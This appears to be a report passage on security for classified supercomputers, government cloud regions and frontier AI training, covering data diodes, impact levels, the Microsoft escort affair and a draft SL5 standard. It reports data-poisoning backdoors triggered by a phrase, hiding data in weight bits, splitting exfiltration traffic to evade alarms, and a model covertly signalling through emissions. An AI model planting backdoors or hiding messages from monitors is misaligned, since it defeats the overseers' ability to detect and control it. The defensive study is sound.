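Some jobs need a whole machine. In early 2008 the Missile Defense Agency used Red Storm to plan how to shoot down a failing American satellite, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *National Security Computing Center open for business*. Sandia dedicated the machine to the mission for a few weeks. Noe, Ballance and colleagues (2010) recall in *Dark Storm* that the machine's own staff did not learn what the calculations were for until months later. This is a good example of the need-to-know rule applied to administrators. When one job takes over a machine, its other users have to wait.

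The mission led to a project called Dark Storm, which offered Red Storm to other national security customers. Sandia planned to give each customer a separate file system outside the machine and connect it only during that customer's turn. Customers could still reach their data between turns, and Sandia would not have to erase the main storage each time. Sandia ran one project at a time and put protecting the customer's information ahead of using the machine fully.

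Keeping the storage outside made it slower. The first external file system reached about 12 gigabytes a second, compared with 46 for Red Storm's internal one, and had no tape backup. Software faults were another problem. Sandia did the early testing on an unclassified system, so it could send error logs to specialists in Europe overnight and have suggestions by the next morning. Specialists without clearances could not have helped this way once the logs were classified.

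The time lost to changeovers depends on how often they happen. Suppose that stopping jobs, erasing memory, changing the connections and testing everything takes 12 hours. The machine would be idle for 3.6 per cent of the time with a changeover every two weeks, and for half the time with one every day. Taking turns therefore suits users who can plan their work in long blocks. It is a poor fit for a frontier training run, which may need thousands of accelerators continuously for months. An urgent military job could interrupt the run, and the developer would then have to store its checkpoints securely until its next turn.

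### Data left in memory

When a program finishes, the operating system marks its memory as free but does not always overwrite the contents at once, so the next program may be able to read them. Guo and colleagues warn that a finished project can leave data in a node's main memory and in its GPUs. During training, each GPU holds part of the model and some of the training data being processed. An Nvidia H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the data left on just one could be substantial, even if it were only a small piece of a frontier model.

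In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits showed that a program could read data another program had left in a small, fast memory inside some GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. The researchers recovered enough data to reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user.

Guo and colleagues recommend resetting GPUs between jobs, restarting nodes, and checking firmware and critical files. They also suggest that operators ask manufacturers for tools to clear the GPUs, because ordinary software may not reach every part of a GPU's memory. Switching the power off clears main memory more thoroughly, but firmware and local drives keep their contents.

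Some supercomputers hold checkpoints temporarily on fast storage inside or near the compute nodes, which is easy to forget when erasing data. An operator can encrypt this storage with a new key for each turn and destroy the key afterwards. Staff could test the whole erasure procedure by filling memory and storage with a known pattern, running the procedure and searching for any of the pattern that remains.

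Restarts also take time. If a node needs ten minutes to restart, restarting it after every two-hour job wastes nearly 8 per cent of its time, while restarting it after every five-day job wastes about 0.1 per cent. An operator could avoid much of this loss by giving one tenant the same nodes for several jobs in a row and restarting them only when the tenant changes.

### Partitions that run at once: CITADEL

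Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee uses a system called CITADEL to run sensitive and open projects on the same supercomputer at the same time (Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, *NCCS introduces CITADEL security framework*, 2021). CITADEL accepts medical records, other personal information, and data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American export rules for military technology. It can therefore serve some defence projects, but it is not for classified information. CITADEL started on a machine called Summit and now also works on Frontier, according to the facility's *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)*.

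CITADEL mainly separates the access and storage zones. Fuson explained in a presentation to users that sensitive projects have their own file systems, login nodes and transfer nodes. Users of these projects need two forms of identification and must connect from an approved network address, but they use the same computing resources as everyone else. CITADEL also keeps sensitive projects apart from one another, so medical data from the Department of Veterans Affairs stays separate from another agency's medical data. Professional testers attacked the system before the laboratory approved it, and the system received outside accreditation.

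This method wastes the least hardware because a free node can take the next job from either group. The main extra equipment is storage. In December 2024 Oak Ridge installed a separate 18-petabyte storage system for CITADEL, and in August 2025 it expanded that system with a cabinet from a retired machine's storage (Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, *Arx2 storage system gets a powerful upgrade*, 2025).

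A Dutch project also restricted the network between nodes. *Secure Platform for Processing Sensitive Data on Shared HPC Systems* (2021) describes a virtual cluster on the supercomputer Cartesius for confidential data from the national statistics office. Within one part of the network, nodes could reach the file server but not each other, so an intruder on one node would have had fewer ways to attack the rest.

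Both systems still depend on shared software and administrators. A flaw in the operating system or in the software that creates virtual machines could let a user escape from a partition, a risk Guo and Tomlinson also identify for AI data centres. A program may also leak information to another on the same processor through small differences in timing. The operator can reduce this danger by giving each node to one user at a time, but that leaves part of the node idle whenever a job is too small to fill it.

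A partition like this may be good enough for medical records, where the likely attackers are criminals and curious insiders. It is a poor choice for weapons data. Red Storm, El Capitan and Venado all kept classified work on a separate network, even though this meant duplicating equipment or taking a machine away from open researchers. In the campus example, the military building should do the same. The AI company would also be wise to insist on its own machines for a frontier run, because a single flaw in shared software could expose its weights to every other tenant. (Commercial clouds rely heavily on partitions too, but with more specialised hardware and software.)

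### One-way links and cross-domain solutions

Even when they are separated, the open and classified sides have to exchange data. Sandia's programmers wrote code on the open side and ran it on the classified side, and Los Alamos had to move a commercial AI model onto a classified network. Files moved onto a classified network may contain malicious software, and secrets may leak in files moved off it.

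A one-way link, or data diode, physically prevents data from travelling in one direction. A typical design uses an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other. No software error or stolen password can make the detector send light back. The sender therefore gets no confirmation that the data arrived, so it includes extra information that the receiver can use to repair errors and a hash for checking each file.

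A one-way link up to the classified side protects the secrets there but still lets malicious files in. A one-way link down from it can send alarms and logs to a monitoring centre without giving outsiders a way in, but it will also carry any secrets that somebody puts into it. Speed can limit AI work. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second moves a terabyte in about 13 minutes but needs more than nine days for a petabyte of training data.

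A cross-domain solution is a controlled device that passes approved data between networks of different classification. It usually checks that a file has a permitted format, then takes it apart and rebuilds it without hidden or active content. It can also look for classification markings and require a digital signature from a human reviewer. It then sends the file on and records the transfer. The device may use internal one-way links so data cannot bypass the checks. In the United States, the NSA sets the security requirements for these devices and keeps a list of approved ones.

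Cross-domain solutions work best on short, rigidly structured messages, such as a ship's position. Their filters can check that a latitude is a number between -90 and 90 and reject everything else. Free text is harder to filter, because someone can describe a secret without using any of the words on the filter's list.

Model weights may be the hardest files to move safely off a classified network, because they consist of billions of numbers that no reviewer can read. If an insider changed only the last binary digit of each parameter in a 100-billion-parameter model, the model would probably work almost as well as before, but those digits could hide 12.5 gigabytes of data, about 15 times as much as Wen Ho Lee copied at Los Alamos. A model can also reproduce secrets from its training data. A site should therefore treat moving a model to a classified network as permanent, and send only results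 that a person can check back to less classified networks.

### The European break-ins of May 2020

In May 2020 attackers showed how easily an intrusion can spread between research centres. On 11 May the University of Edinburgh closed access to ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, after an attack on its login nodes. Operators in the German state of Baden-Württemberg closed access to several machines the same day. Over the following days, centres in Jülich, Munich and Dresden and the Swiss national centre also restricted access. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024) cites a report in the trade publication HPCwire that the attacks forced machines offline during COVID-19 research.

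The attackers used stolen login details for SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote research computer. Many researchers have accounts at several centres and log in from one to another. They may reuse a password, or leave the file that serves as their digital key on a shared machine. An attacker who gains administrator rights on that machine can collect these details from many users and use them to log in at other centres, where each login appears to come from a known user with a valid key.

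The security team of EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, found that attackers in one group of incidents had used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. The motive for the other attacks was less clear. Some people suspected espionage because several of the centres were supporting COVID-19 research, but no public evidence has confirmed this or ruled it out.

ARCHER stayed closed to users for more than a week, and its operators cancelled every existing password and SSH key. Stolen passwords and keys would have been much less useful if every centre had also required a code from a separate device, as Oak Ridge does for its main supercomputers. Guo and colleagues call this a proven way to reduce unauthorised access.

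The attacks show a risk that federations such as the Genesis Mission also face, because a centre with good security still has to trust logins from partners whose security may be worse. Physical separation would have helped. Users could reach Red Storm's classified side only from a classified network, so a key stolen from a university would not have been enough to log in. On a partitioned machine, an attacker who logged in as an open user and gained administrator rights might have reached both sides.

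### The alleged theft from Tianjin

The National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, China, serves more than 6,000 clients in research, industry and defence. A person or group called FlamingChina claims to have stolen more than 10 petabytes of data from it, according to Tom's Hardware's *10 petabytes of sensitive data stolen from China's National Supercomputing Center*, which relies on reporting by CNN.

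The seller posted a sample on Telegram in February and claimed to have work linked to China's main state aircraft companies and the National University of Defense Technology. It asked for thousands of dollars in cryptocurrency for part of the collection and hundreds of thousands for all of it. The seller said it had entered through a compromised VPN, an encrypted connection for remote users, and then used a network of hijacked computers to take the data out in small amounts over about six months.

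Analysts who saw samples found documents marked "secret" in Chinese, engineering files, simulation results, and images of bombs and missiles. Several security experts told CNN that the samples looked genuine and resembled what they would expect from a supercomputing centre.

CNN could not confirm where the files came from or whether the theft was real. The samples are reasonable evidence that the seller has some sensitive Chinese files, but weak evidence for the seller's account of how it got them. They are even weaker evidence for the total amount of data claimed, because a seller with a few gigabytes of impressive files has a reason to claim petabytes. The files might instead have come from one or more of the centre's clients. The figure of 6,000 clients does not mean that 6,000 organisations lost data, though Tom's Hardware presents it that way in one passage.

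### Five gigabits a second for six months

To take ten petabytes in six months, as claimed, the thief would have had to copy out about 5 gigabits every second, day and night, or some 55 terabytes a day. If the transfers had run only eight hours a day, the rate would have been about 15 gigabits a second.

A large supercomputing centre could probably send data at the rate in the Tianjin claim. In 2006 each side of Red Storm could send 25 gigabytes a second to other systems, about 40 times that rate. But the connection out of the site matters more than the machine's own speed. Jefferson and Sturtevant describe a link of only 100 megabits a second between Red Storm's open side and outside users in 2005. At that rate, 10 petabytes would have taken about 25 years to send.

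The cost of storing the data is a bigger reason for doubt. Ten petabytes would fill 500 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. At $400 a drive, that is $200,000 before any servers or backup copies, and the seller was asking only hundreds of thousands of dollars for everything. Sending the full collection to a buyer at one gigabit a second would also take two and a half years. The seller might have spread the data over hijacked computers or stolen storage, so the claim could still be true. But the seller may also have copied much less than 10 petabytes and advertised the total size of the files it could see.

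If the claim is true, the centre's outbound monitoring failed badly, and it may have failed because the seller split the traffic among 1,000 destinations. At a total of 5 gigabits a second, each destination would receive only 5 megabits a second, about as much as one person watching high-definition video. An alarm triggered by a single large transfer would miss this. An alarm on the site's total outgoing traffic would have a better chance, but only if the centre normally sent out much less than 5 gigabits a second. If it already sent 50, the theft would have added just 10 per cent, which could be mistaken for normal variation.

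Monitoring should therefore add up traffic over weeks as well as seconds, for each account, project and destination. It should also compare what left the site with what users asked to transfer. A project with 20 terabytes of results has no reason to send out 200. This comparison would be useful even at a busy centre, where a theft may be small compared with all other traffic. It would have to cover the transfer nodes, which often bypass the main firewall.

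Separation would make this monitoring easier. A classified machine with no internet connection should send nothing over the internet, so even a small outgoing flow would be suspicious. Theft is much harder to spot at a centre where thousands of clients download large results every day. Guo and Tomlinson suggest that high-security AI data centres also limit the speed of outgoing connections.

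## Government cloud regions compared with classified computing

A military user who needs a secure machine can also rent one. Cloud companies sell computing from regions, each a group of data centres that the company manages as a unit. Almost any paying customer can use an ordinary region, and engineers in several countries may help run it. In a government cloud region, the company sells much the same services but limits who may rent them, who may work on them and where the data may go. Amazon opened GovCloud in 2011, and Microsoft has a similar one called Azure Government. These regions hold unclassified data and are connected to the internet.

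Classified work runs in separate, air-gapped regions, with no network connection to the internet or to the cloud provider's other regions. Amazon opened one for Top Secret data in 2014 and another for Secret data in 2017. Users reach them only over the government's classified networks. The Pentagon buys cloud services, from unclassified to Top Secret, under a joint contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a guide by Knox Systems, which sells government cloud services.

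A government cloud does not always run on separate equipment. Microsoft's Government Community Cloud (GCC) shares a login directory with Microsoft's commercial customers. Google runs much of its government service in its ordinary regions and uses software to restrict where data goes and which staff can reach it.

### FedRAMP

Federal agencies that buy cloud services use the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011 so that many agencies could rely on one security assessment instead of each doing its own. The provider describes how it meets a set of controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, and an outside assessor tests them. The Defense Department builds on two of FedRAMP's control sets, Moderate and High.

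FedRAMP launched new consolidated rules on 24 June 2026. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists logging and monitoring every change to a service among the signs of good security. Where reasonable, providers should also make changes by installing a new, recorded version of the software instead of altering a running system directly. A colleague can then review the change before it takes effect, which is much harder when an engineer types commands into a live machine.

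### Impact levels 2, 4, 5 and 6

The Defense Department adds its own requirements, graded by impact level. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's computing, sets them out in a guide that it revises often. There are four levels because DISA merged level 1 into level 2 and level 3 into level 4.

The latest release of the guide is Version 1, Release 7, dated 30 June 2026. It mainly changes the rules on staff and facilities, according to InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that prepares providers for assessment. The table's staffing rules for levels 4 to 6 reflect that release. The rest of the table is based on an earlier release, DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

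| Level | Data allowed | Separation from other tenants | Staff with access to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other unclassified data of low sensitivity | Software; the public may use the same service | Any nationality; basic background check |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which the law requires agencies to protect, and data that supports military operations | Strong software separation, with monitoring for attempts to cross it | US citizens, nationals or permanent residents; the type of investigation used for a Secret clearance |
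| 5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems | Software between federal tenants; separate hardware from everyone else | As for level 4 |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Dedicated hardware in a closed environment; software between Secret tenants | US citizens with a Secret clearance and need-to-know |

At every level, the data must stay under exclusive American legal jurisdiction. It is normally kept in the United States, in its territories or on Defense Department property, though an official can authorise other locations. Copies of non-sensitive data may also be stored on content delivery networks anywhere in the world.

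The January 2025 release contained conflicting separation rules for level 5. One passage allowed software separation from non-military tenants, while the detailed rule required hardware not shared with anyone outside the federal government. DISA noted that the detailed rule was under review.

Even at level 6, tenants share hardware. Two agencies with Secret projects may use the same server, and software stops each from reading the other's files. If that software fails, cleared people will see secrets they have no need to know, though the data should stay inside the Secret environment. DISA's guide does not cover Top Secret regions, which follow other military and intelligence rules.

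The staffing rules became much stricter in June 2026. Under the earlier release, some staff at levels 4 and 5 needed only a lighter investigation. Release 7 treats everyone at the provider who has access to the system as an administrator. InfusionPoints reads this as covering contractors, support engineers and on-call staff, as well as people with special privileges.

InfusionPoints wants the change phased in because providers can't control how quickly the government investigates people. The company sells help with such transitions, but a contractor's Secret clearance does take more than six months on average. In the meantime, providers can record the missing investigations in a remediation plan and agree on temporary access with the authorising official. A region with level 5 approval may therefore still have staff who don't meet the level 5 rule.

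### A locked cage in a commercial data centre

A military tenant can also keep its equipment in its own enclosure inside a commercial building. DISA treats this equipment as "virtually on-premises", almost as if it were on a base, provided it serves only the Defense Department and connects to the department's network. The equipment must be in a separate room, a cage or at least locked cabinets with fixed sides. An electronic system must record everyone who enters and leaves, and the building's owner must monitor the outside of the space with cameras and alarms.

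DISA strongly recommends that the department also run its own cameras and motion sensors inside the enclosure, but doesn't require them. Without them, the department depends on the landlord to report an intruder. The enclosure also shares the building's power and cooling with the hall's other tenants, so this arrangement has many of the weaknesses of a dual-use campus.

### Keys, leaks and old drives

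Customers must be able to encrypt their stored data with keys that they alone control. This limits what the provider's staff can read, and it also helps when someone puts secret data on the wrong system. In an ordinary computer room, staff would remove the affected drive and erase or destroy it. A cloud spreads copies across many drives that other tenants also use, so the customer deletes the key instead, without having to tell the provider that anything secret was there.

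This works only if the customer has used many keys, because if one key covered everything, deleting it would destroy all of the customer's data. It also protects only stored data, not a model in memory during training.

When drives reach the end of their lives, providers at levels 4 and 5 may erase and reuse them, but must destroy any they are not sure they have erased. At level 6, on-premises providers must follow the NSA's rules for classified drives and may not reuse the drives for less sensitive work.

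### Who approves a cloud service

Approval takes two steps. DISA first gives a provisional authorisation to a particular service, such as a provider's storage product. An authorising official for the military customer then accepts the risk of putting specific work on it. For unclassified services, the assessor checks the data centre as part of the service. DISA does not authorise data centres separately.

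Level 6 also requires clearances for the company, its facility and its staff. DCSA can't clear a facility until the provider has a classified contract, and the provider can't get level 6 authorisation without a cleared facility. A newcomer therefore has to win a classified contract first, which favours companies that already have classified regions.

Congress wants cloud systems to be authorised faster. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that section 1521 requires deadlines for the officials who authorise them. Deadlines would stop applications from sitting in a queue, but would give officials less time to question vague answers.

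### Cloud regions and a classified supercomputer

| | Ordinary commercial region | GovCloud-type region, levels 4 and 5 | Level 6 region | Government-run classified supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Guarded data centre, to the provider's own standard | Similar building, normally in the United States | Facility approved for Secret information, on a base or at a cleared company | Approved building on a guarded laboratory site |
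| Staff | Provider's choice, often from several countries | Investigated US citizens, nationals or permanent residents | US citizens with clearances | Laboratory staff with clearances; uncleared technicians need escorts |
| Network | Internet | Internet, plus private links to the military's unclassified network | Secret network only | Laboratory's classified network |
| Separation | Software between all customers | Software; separate hardware from non-federal tenants at level 5 | Dedicated hardware; software between agencies | Separate machine; file permissions between users |
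| Hardware custody | Provider | Provider | Usually the provider, under classified rules | Government owns it; a contractor usually runs it |
| Who accredits | No government official, unless an agency uses it | DISA, then the customer's authorising official | As for levels 4 and 5, with DCSA clearing company facilities | Energy Department authorising official |

Moving from an ordinary region to a GovCloud-type region mainly changes who staffs the region and who else uses it. DISA notes that commercial clouds with level 4 or 5 approval are still accessible from the internet. Guarded gateways protect the military network from the cloud, but they do not protect the applications in the cloud.

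The move to level 6 is much bigger because it removes internet access, commercial tenants and uncleared staff all at once. A level 6 region therefore resembles a government-run classified supercomputer more than it resembles GovCloud. The main remaining difference is custody. Officials can inspect the hardware of a government machine whenever they like, but in a provider's region they depend more on contracts and audits.

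Government custody is not automatically safer. Los Alamos lost track of two hard drives with nuclear weapons data even though it had cleared staff and guarded buildings. A large provider may also update its servers faster than a laboratory can. But the provider builds every region from largely the same software, and DISA expects a level 6 service to be an exact or close copy of the commercial one, so a flaw in the commercial service may also be in the classified copy.

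### The digital escorts

For nearly a decade, Microsoft engineers in China helped maintain Defense Department cloud systems that held data at levels 4 and 5. The department required people who handled this data to be American citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft worked around the rule by using "digital escorts", workers in the United States with security clearances.

ProPublica revealed the practice in July 2025. In a typical session it described, an engineer in China took on a repair job and met an escort by video. The engineer briefly explained the task and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system. About 50 escorts at one contractor handled hundreds of these exchanges a month with staff in China. The contractor advertised for an escort at a starting wage of $18 an hour. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, and technical skills were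 only preferred.

A former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system admitted that escorts would have "no idea" if a script with a harmless name did something malicious, but he thought the escorted engineers could do only limited damage. The escorts at least witnessed the work and provided a record of it.

Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who proposed escorts, recalled that defence officials had suggested hiring American citizens to do the work directly, which he considered too expensive. He also argued that the government already bought software without knowing the nationality of everyone who had written it. This is a fair point about software, and it applies even at level 6, where the workforce is cleared. But companies can review and test a product before they release it, while commands that an escort pastes into a running system are checked only if the escort understands them.

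Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that escorts were trained, and that an employee in the United States reviewed requests through an internal process called Lockbox. It later added that it had monitored the sessions closely. Logs could help investigators afterwards, but a malicious command may do damage before anyone reads them.

Microsoft also maintained it had told the government about the arrangement. ProPublica then obtained the 125-page security plan the company had given DISA in February 2025. Several paragraphs described screened operators escorting "non-screened personnel" but did not mention China or foreign engineers. DISA accepted the plan.

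An outside assessor should have been able to fill such gaps, but cloud providers choose and pay their assessors. A former FedRAMP-linked official compared this to a restaurant hiring its own health inspector. Microsoft had demonstrated the escort process to its assessor, Kratos, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos strongly denied that payment influenced its work. Even if the denial is accurate, officials still depend on what the provider and its assessor choose to explain.

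After promising to stop using engineers in China for Defense Department systems, Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar escort arrangement in GCC, its cloud for civilian agencies.

### How the rules on escorts changed

In August 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced a letter of concern to Microsoft, an outside audit, and an investigation into whether the engineers had inserted anything into the department's systems. According to ProPublica, a letter of concern is milder than a cure notice, which can lead to a contract's termination. By the end of December, the department had not told ProPublica the status of the audit or the investigation. No public evidence shows that an engineer misused the arrangement, but the escorts' lack of expertise made misuse hard to detect.

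The department changed its cloud rules in September. According to ProPublica, the new rules still let foreign engineers work under escort if they came from "non-adversarial countries". Escorts had to understand the technology they supervised, and providers had to log the identities of the escort and the engineer, the engineer's country and every command. NIST's guidance had long called for technically qualified escorts, so the department was partly restating a principle that Microsoft's arrangement had not followed.

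Congress went further on nationality in December, when the defence act for 2026 required the secretary to bar people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the Pentagon's clouds. The word "indirect" matters because Microsoft had said its engineers never had direct access. The secretary also had to brief Congress by 1 June 2026 and must do so annually for the next three years.

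Release 7 of DISA's guide then limited escorting to physical access, for people such as cleaners and delivery staff who have no electronic access. InfusionPoints interprets this to mean that anyone who runs commands, connects remotely or provides technical support must personally meet the staffing rules. If assessors apply the rule that way, it ends digital escorting at levels 4 to 6, including for engineers from friendly countries.

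These rules address foreign staff, but American engineers can also be bribed. The Pentagon has separately ordered a review of cloud providers' insider-threat programmes, according to GovWin IQ's *Recent Defense Cloud Security Guidance and the Implications for Contractors*.

### The stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, intruders linked to China used one of Microsoft's signing keys to read the email of senior American officials, without entering a data centre or stealing the officials' passwords. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the provider issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The mail server accepts any token with a valid signature, so a thief who has the key can make tokens for other people's accounts.

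The stolen key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government mailboxes too. The intruders reached 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, ProPublica noted in its account of the escorts. The stolen emails were unclassified.

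The Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents, reported in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused an outage, and had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. Other large providers had better controls. The Board also criticised Microsoft for taking months to correct a mistaken public explanation of the theft. When the report was published, Microsoft still did not know how the intruders had obtained the key.

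The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, because its staff had written a special alert and the department paid extra for detailed mailbox logs. Customers without those logs had little chance of noticing. The Board recommended that providers supply such logs at no extra charge, and Microsoft expanded free access to them.

Customer-controlled encryption might not have stopped this theft, since a mail service that can decrypt messages for its users will also decrypt them for someone with a convincing forged token. Separate login systems offer better protection. An outsider could not have used the key against an air-gapped region, because they could not have reached the mail server to present the token. An insider with that region's own signing key could still impersonate its users, so the region has to keep the key in tamper-resistant hardware and replace it regularly.

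The government can no longer ask the Board to examine failures like the escort affair, because the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. The Board's 2024 report did not mention escorts.

### AI models in classified clouds

AI companies' models already run on classified networks. In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in an air-gapped Top Secret cloud for American intelligence agencies. That November, Anthropic, Amazon and the software company Palantir announced a service offering Claude models at Impact Level 6. In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies to bring more models onto its classified networks.

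The company normally trains the model on its own commercial machines, and staff then copy the finished weights into the classified region. When an analyst asks a question, software can fetch relevant documents and give them to the model with the question. The model uses the documents to write its answer, but its weights don't change. Microsoft said the model in its 2024 system could read files but did not learn from them.

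Retrieving documents has a security advantage over training a model on them. Retrieval software can check whether an analyst has permission to read a report before fetching it. A model trained on the report may repeat its contents to anyone who can query it, and no reliable method can remove a single secret from the weights. An agency that trained one model on reports from many compartments would therefore weaken the need-to-know rule.

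Government programmes have trained smaller models on classified data for years, for example to find vehicles in surveillance images. No AI company has publicly confirmed training a frontier model from scratch on classified data in one of these clouds. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with a smaller set of examples, is more likely because it needs far less computing. Some agencies may already fine-tune models in secret, but the public announcements of these services do not confirm it.

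In September 2026, Microsoft began offering selected agencies and partners a preview of MDASH in its government cloud. MDASH is a group of AI agents that search code for weaknesses and then try to exploit them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*). Such a tool could find flaws like the one that let a consumer key open government mailboxes. It needs enough access to test an attack, so the operator should restrict and log its account as strictly as an administrator's.

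### Is there room for a frontier training run?

Access rules would exclude most frontier training runs before capacity became a problem. A level 6 region serves federal agencies and contractors doing classified government work, so a company can't rent part of one just to train a commercial model. DISA says contractors' use of levels 4 and 5 is also mainly to fulfill their government contracts. The company in the third building of the campus example would need a government project, or a provider willing to build something similar for it under a private contract.

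Providers don't publish how many accelerators their classified regions have, but the number needed for a large training run can be estimated. California's law on frontier developers covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and might average 40 per cent of that in a long run. Finishing 10^26 calculations in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts. A run ten times larger would need about 320,000 H100s and 450 megawatts to finish in the same time.

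In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing to its GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions for the American government, with construction to begin in 2026. If a third of that capacity went to one Secret site, the site could power roughly 300,000 H100s, which is ample for the smaller run and almost enough for the larger one. But Amazon has not said how it will divide the capacity, and accelerators spread across several regions would be much harder to use for a single run.

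El Capitan, a classified government machine, may already be big enough to train a model that requires 10^26 calculations. It has more than 44,000 AMD chips, each with a peak speed for AI training close to an H100's. At 40 per cent efficiency, it could finish the training in a little over two months. The software might not reach that efficiency on a machine built for simulations, and the laboratory would have to suspend most of its nuclear weapons work while the model trained.

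## What frontier training runs need from these standards

The government developed its rules for classified computing around documents, databases and simulations. A frontier training run needs many of the same protections, but it has some features that those rules did not have to cover.

### How a training run differs from a classified database

Most of the value of a training run ends up in one set of weights, which takes up a few terabytes. In an intelligence archive, the value is spread over millions of files, so a thief who takes one file in a hundred still gets something useful. Half a model is almost useless, so a thief has to take nearly all of the weights, which helps the defender a little. But a thief who succeeds gets most of the run's value in a single theft.

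An operator who saves a checkpoint every hour makes 2,160 copies of the model in a 90-day run, and has to delete or guard each one. An archive can raise an alarm when someone opens thousands of files in a day, but heavy reading is normal during training. Thousands of accelerators read the whole model every few seconds, so a copy is suspicious only if it goes somewhere unusual.

Researchers change the training code daily, while the operator of a classified system can often leave its software unchanged for months. Each change gives a saboteur another chance to do slight damage that looks like an ordinary poor result. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The models behaved normally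 until someone entered a trigger phrase, and then produced gibberish.

Model weights also lose value faster than most state secrets. A bomb design is still dangerous after 40 years, but better models may overtake a stolen one within a year or two. Delaying a thief by a year therefore helps an AI developer much more than it helps a weapons laboratory.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The most detailed attempt to adapt the government's rules is a draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026), who work for the Security Level 5 Task Force. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes the group. About 100 engineers and security specialists from AI developers, government and data centre companies take part in its technical work. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to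 the draft, though the task force notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

The task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. SL5 is the security level meant to stop the top operations of the most capable states. The first version of the draft standard covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as changes to buildings and chips. It adds instructions to NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, and later versions will build on the Pentagon's Impact Level 6. The draft is voluntary, but the Pentagon could borrow from it for the strictest tier of its section 1513 framework.

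Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that is close to automating AI research. Such a company may earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it, so it can keep the model off the internet, which isn't possible for a company that wants the same model to serve millions of customers.

The draft covers models above a threshold the company chooses, along with the research behind them. It also covers inputs that could poison a model and outputs a rival could use to train an imitation. Unlike RAND's 2024 security levels, it deals with sabotage and availability as well as theft.

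### Weight enclaves and signed code

The draft has two layers of isolation. The outer layer is an air-gapped network for developing, training and internally using models. It can include offices and data centres in several cities. Traffic between these sites must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic.

The weight enclaves inside that network are groups of machines with direct access to the weights. They are used to train, fine-tune and run the model, and to study its inner workings. Each enclave must be in a single facility, such as one data centre building, and no network link may connect it directly to another enclave.

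Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and the accelerators must check the signatures themselves, so that an intruder who takes over a server cannot simply load a new program onto the accelerators. Researchers may not open interactive sessions in the enclave. The rules are looser in the rest of the air-gapped network, where AI models may write and run experiments without full human review, in confined machines with few privileges.

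Signatures cannot prevent every leak, because two approved programs may each be harmless alone but leak weights when an attacker runs them in a particular order. The accelerator's firmware could allow only approved sequences, or engineers could merge many steps into one program and check it as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether either approach is practical for ordinary training.

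Outside data first goes to separate staging machines, where software screens it for poisoned or otherwise hostile content. People then review all or a sample of the flagged items. They could not review everything, because a training set of 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) would take one person about 57,000 years to read at 250 words a minute. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening does not stop a sophisticated attacker, which leaves the defense against poisoned data as one of the weakest points in their design.

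### Red Zones, Black Zones and five vetting tiers

Every machine and terminal on the air-gapped network must be in a Red Zone, an area built to the SCIF rules. A Black Zone may be in the same building but has no network path to protected information. A company needs fewer of the SCIF rules to guard against theft of weights and encryption keys than to guard against sabotage, theft of research methods or a model that acts on its own.

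All entrances to a Red Zone have interlocking doors, and wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned inside. Racks that process protected models also need their own shielding that cuts radio signals to a ten-billionth of their power across a wide range of frequencies. Thiergart and colleagues worry about ordinary eavesdropping, and also that an advanced model could send a message by deliberately varying a machine's emissions.

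Staff are vetted at one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a private version of the government's long security questionnaire. People at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. People at the fourth must also give notice of travel, and investigators interview them and their references. The fifth level is for custodians of the weights, who accept intensive monitoring and restrictions after they leave. The company rescreens the lowest level every 18 months and the highest every 13.

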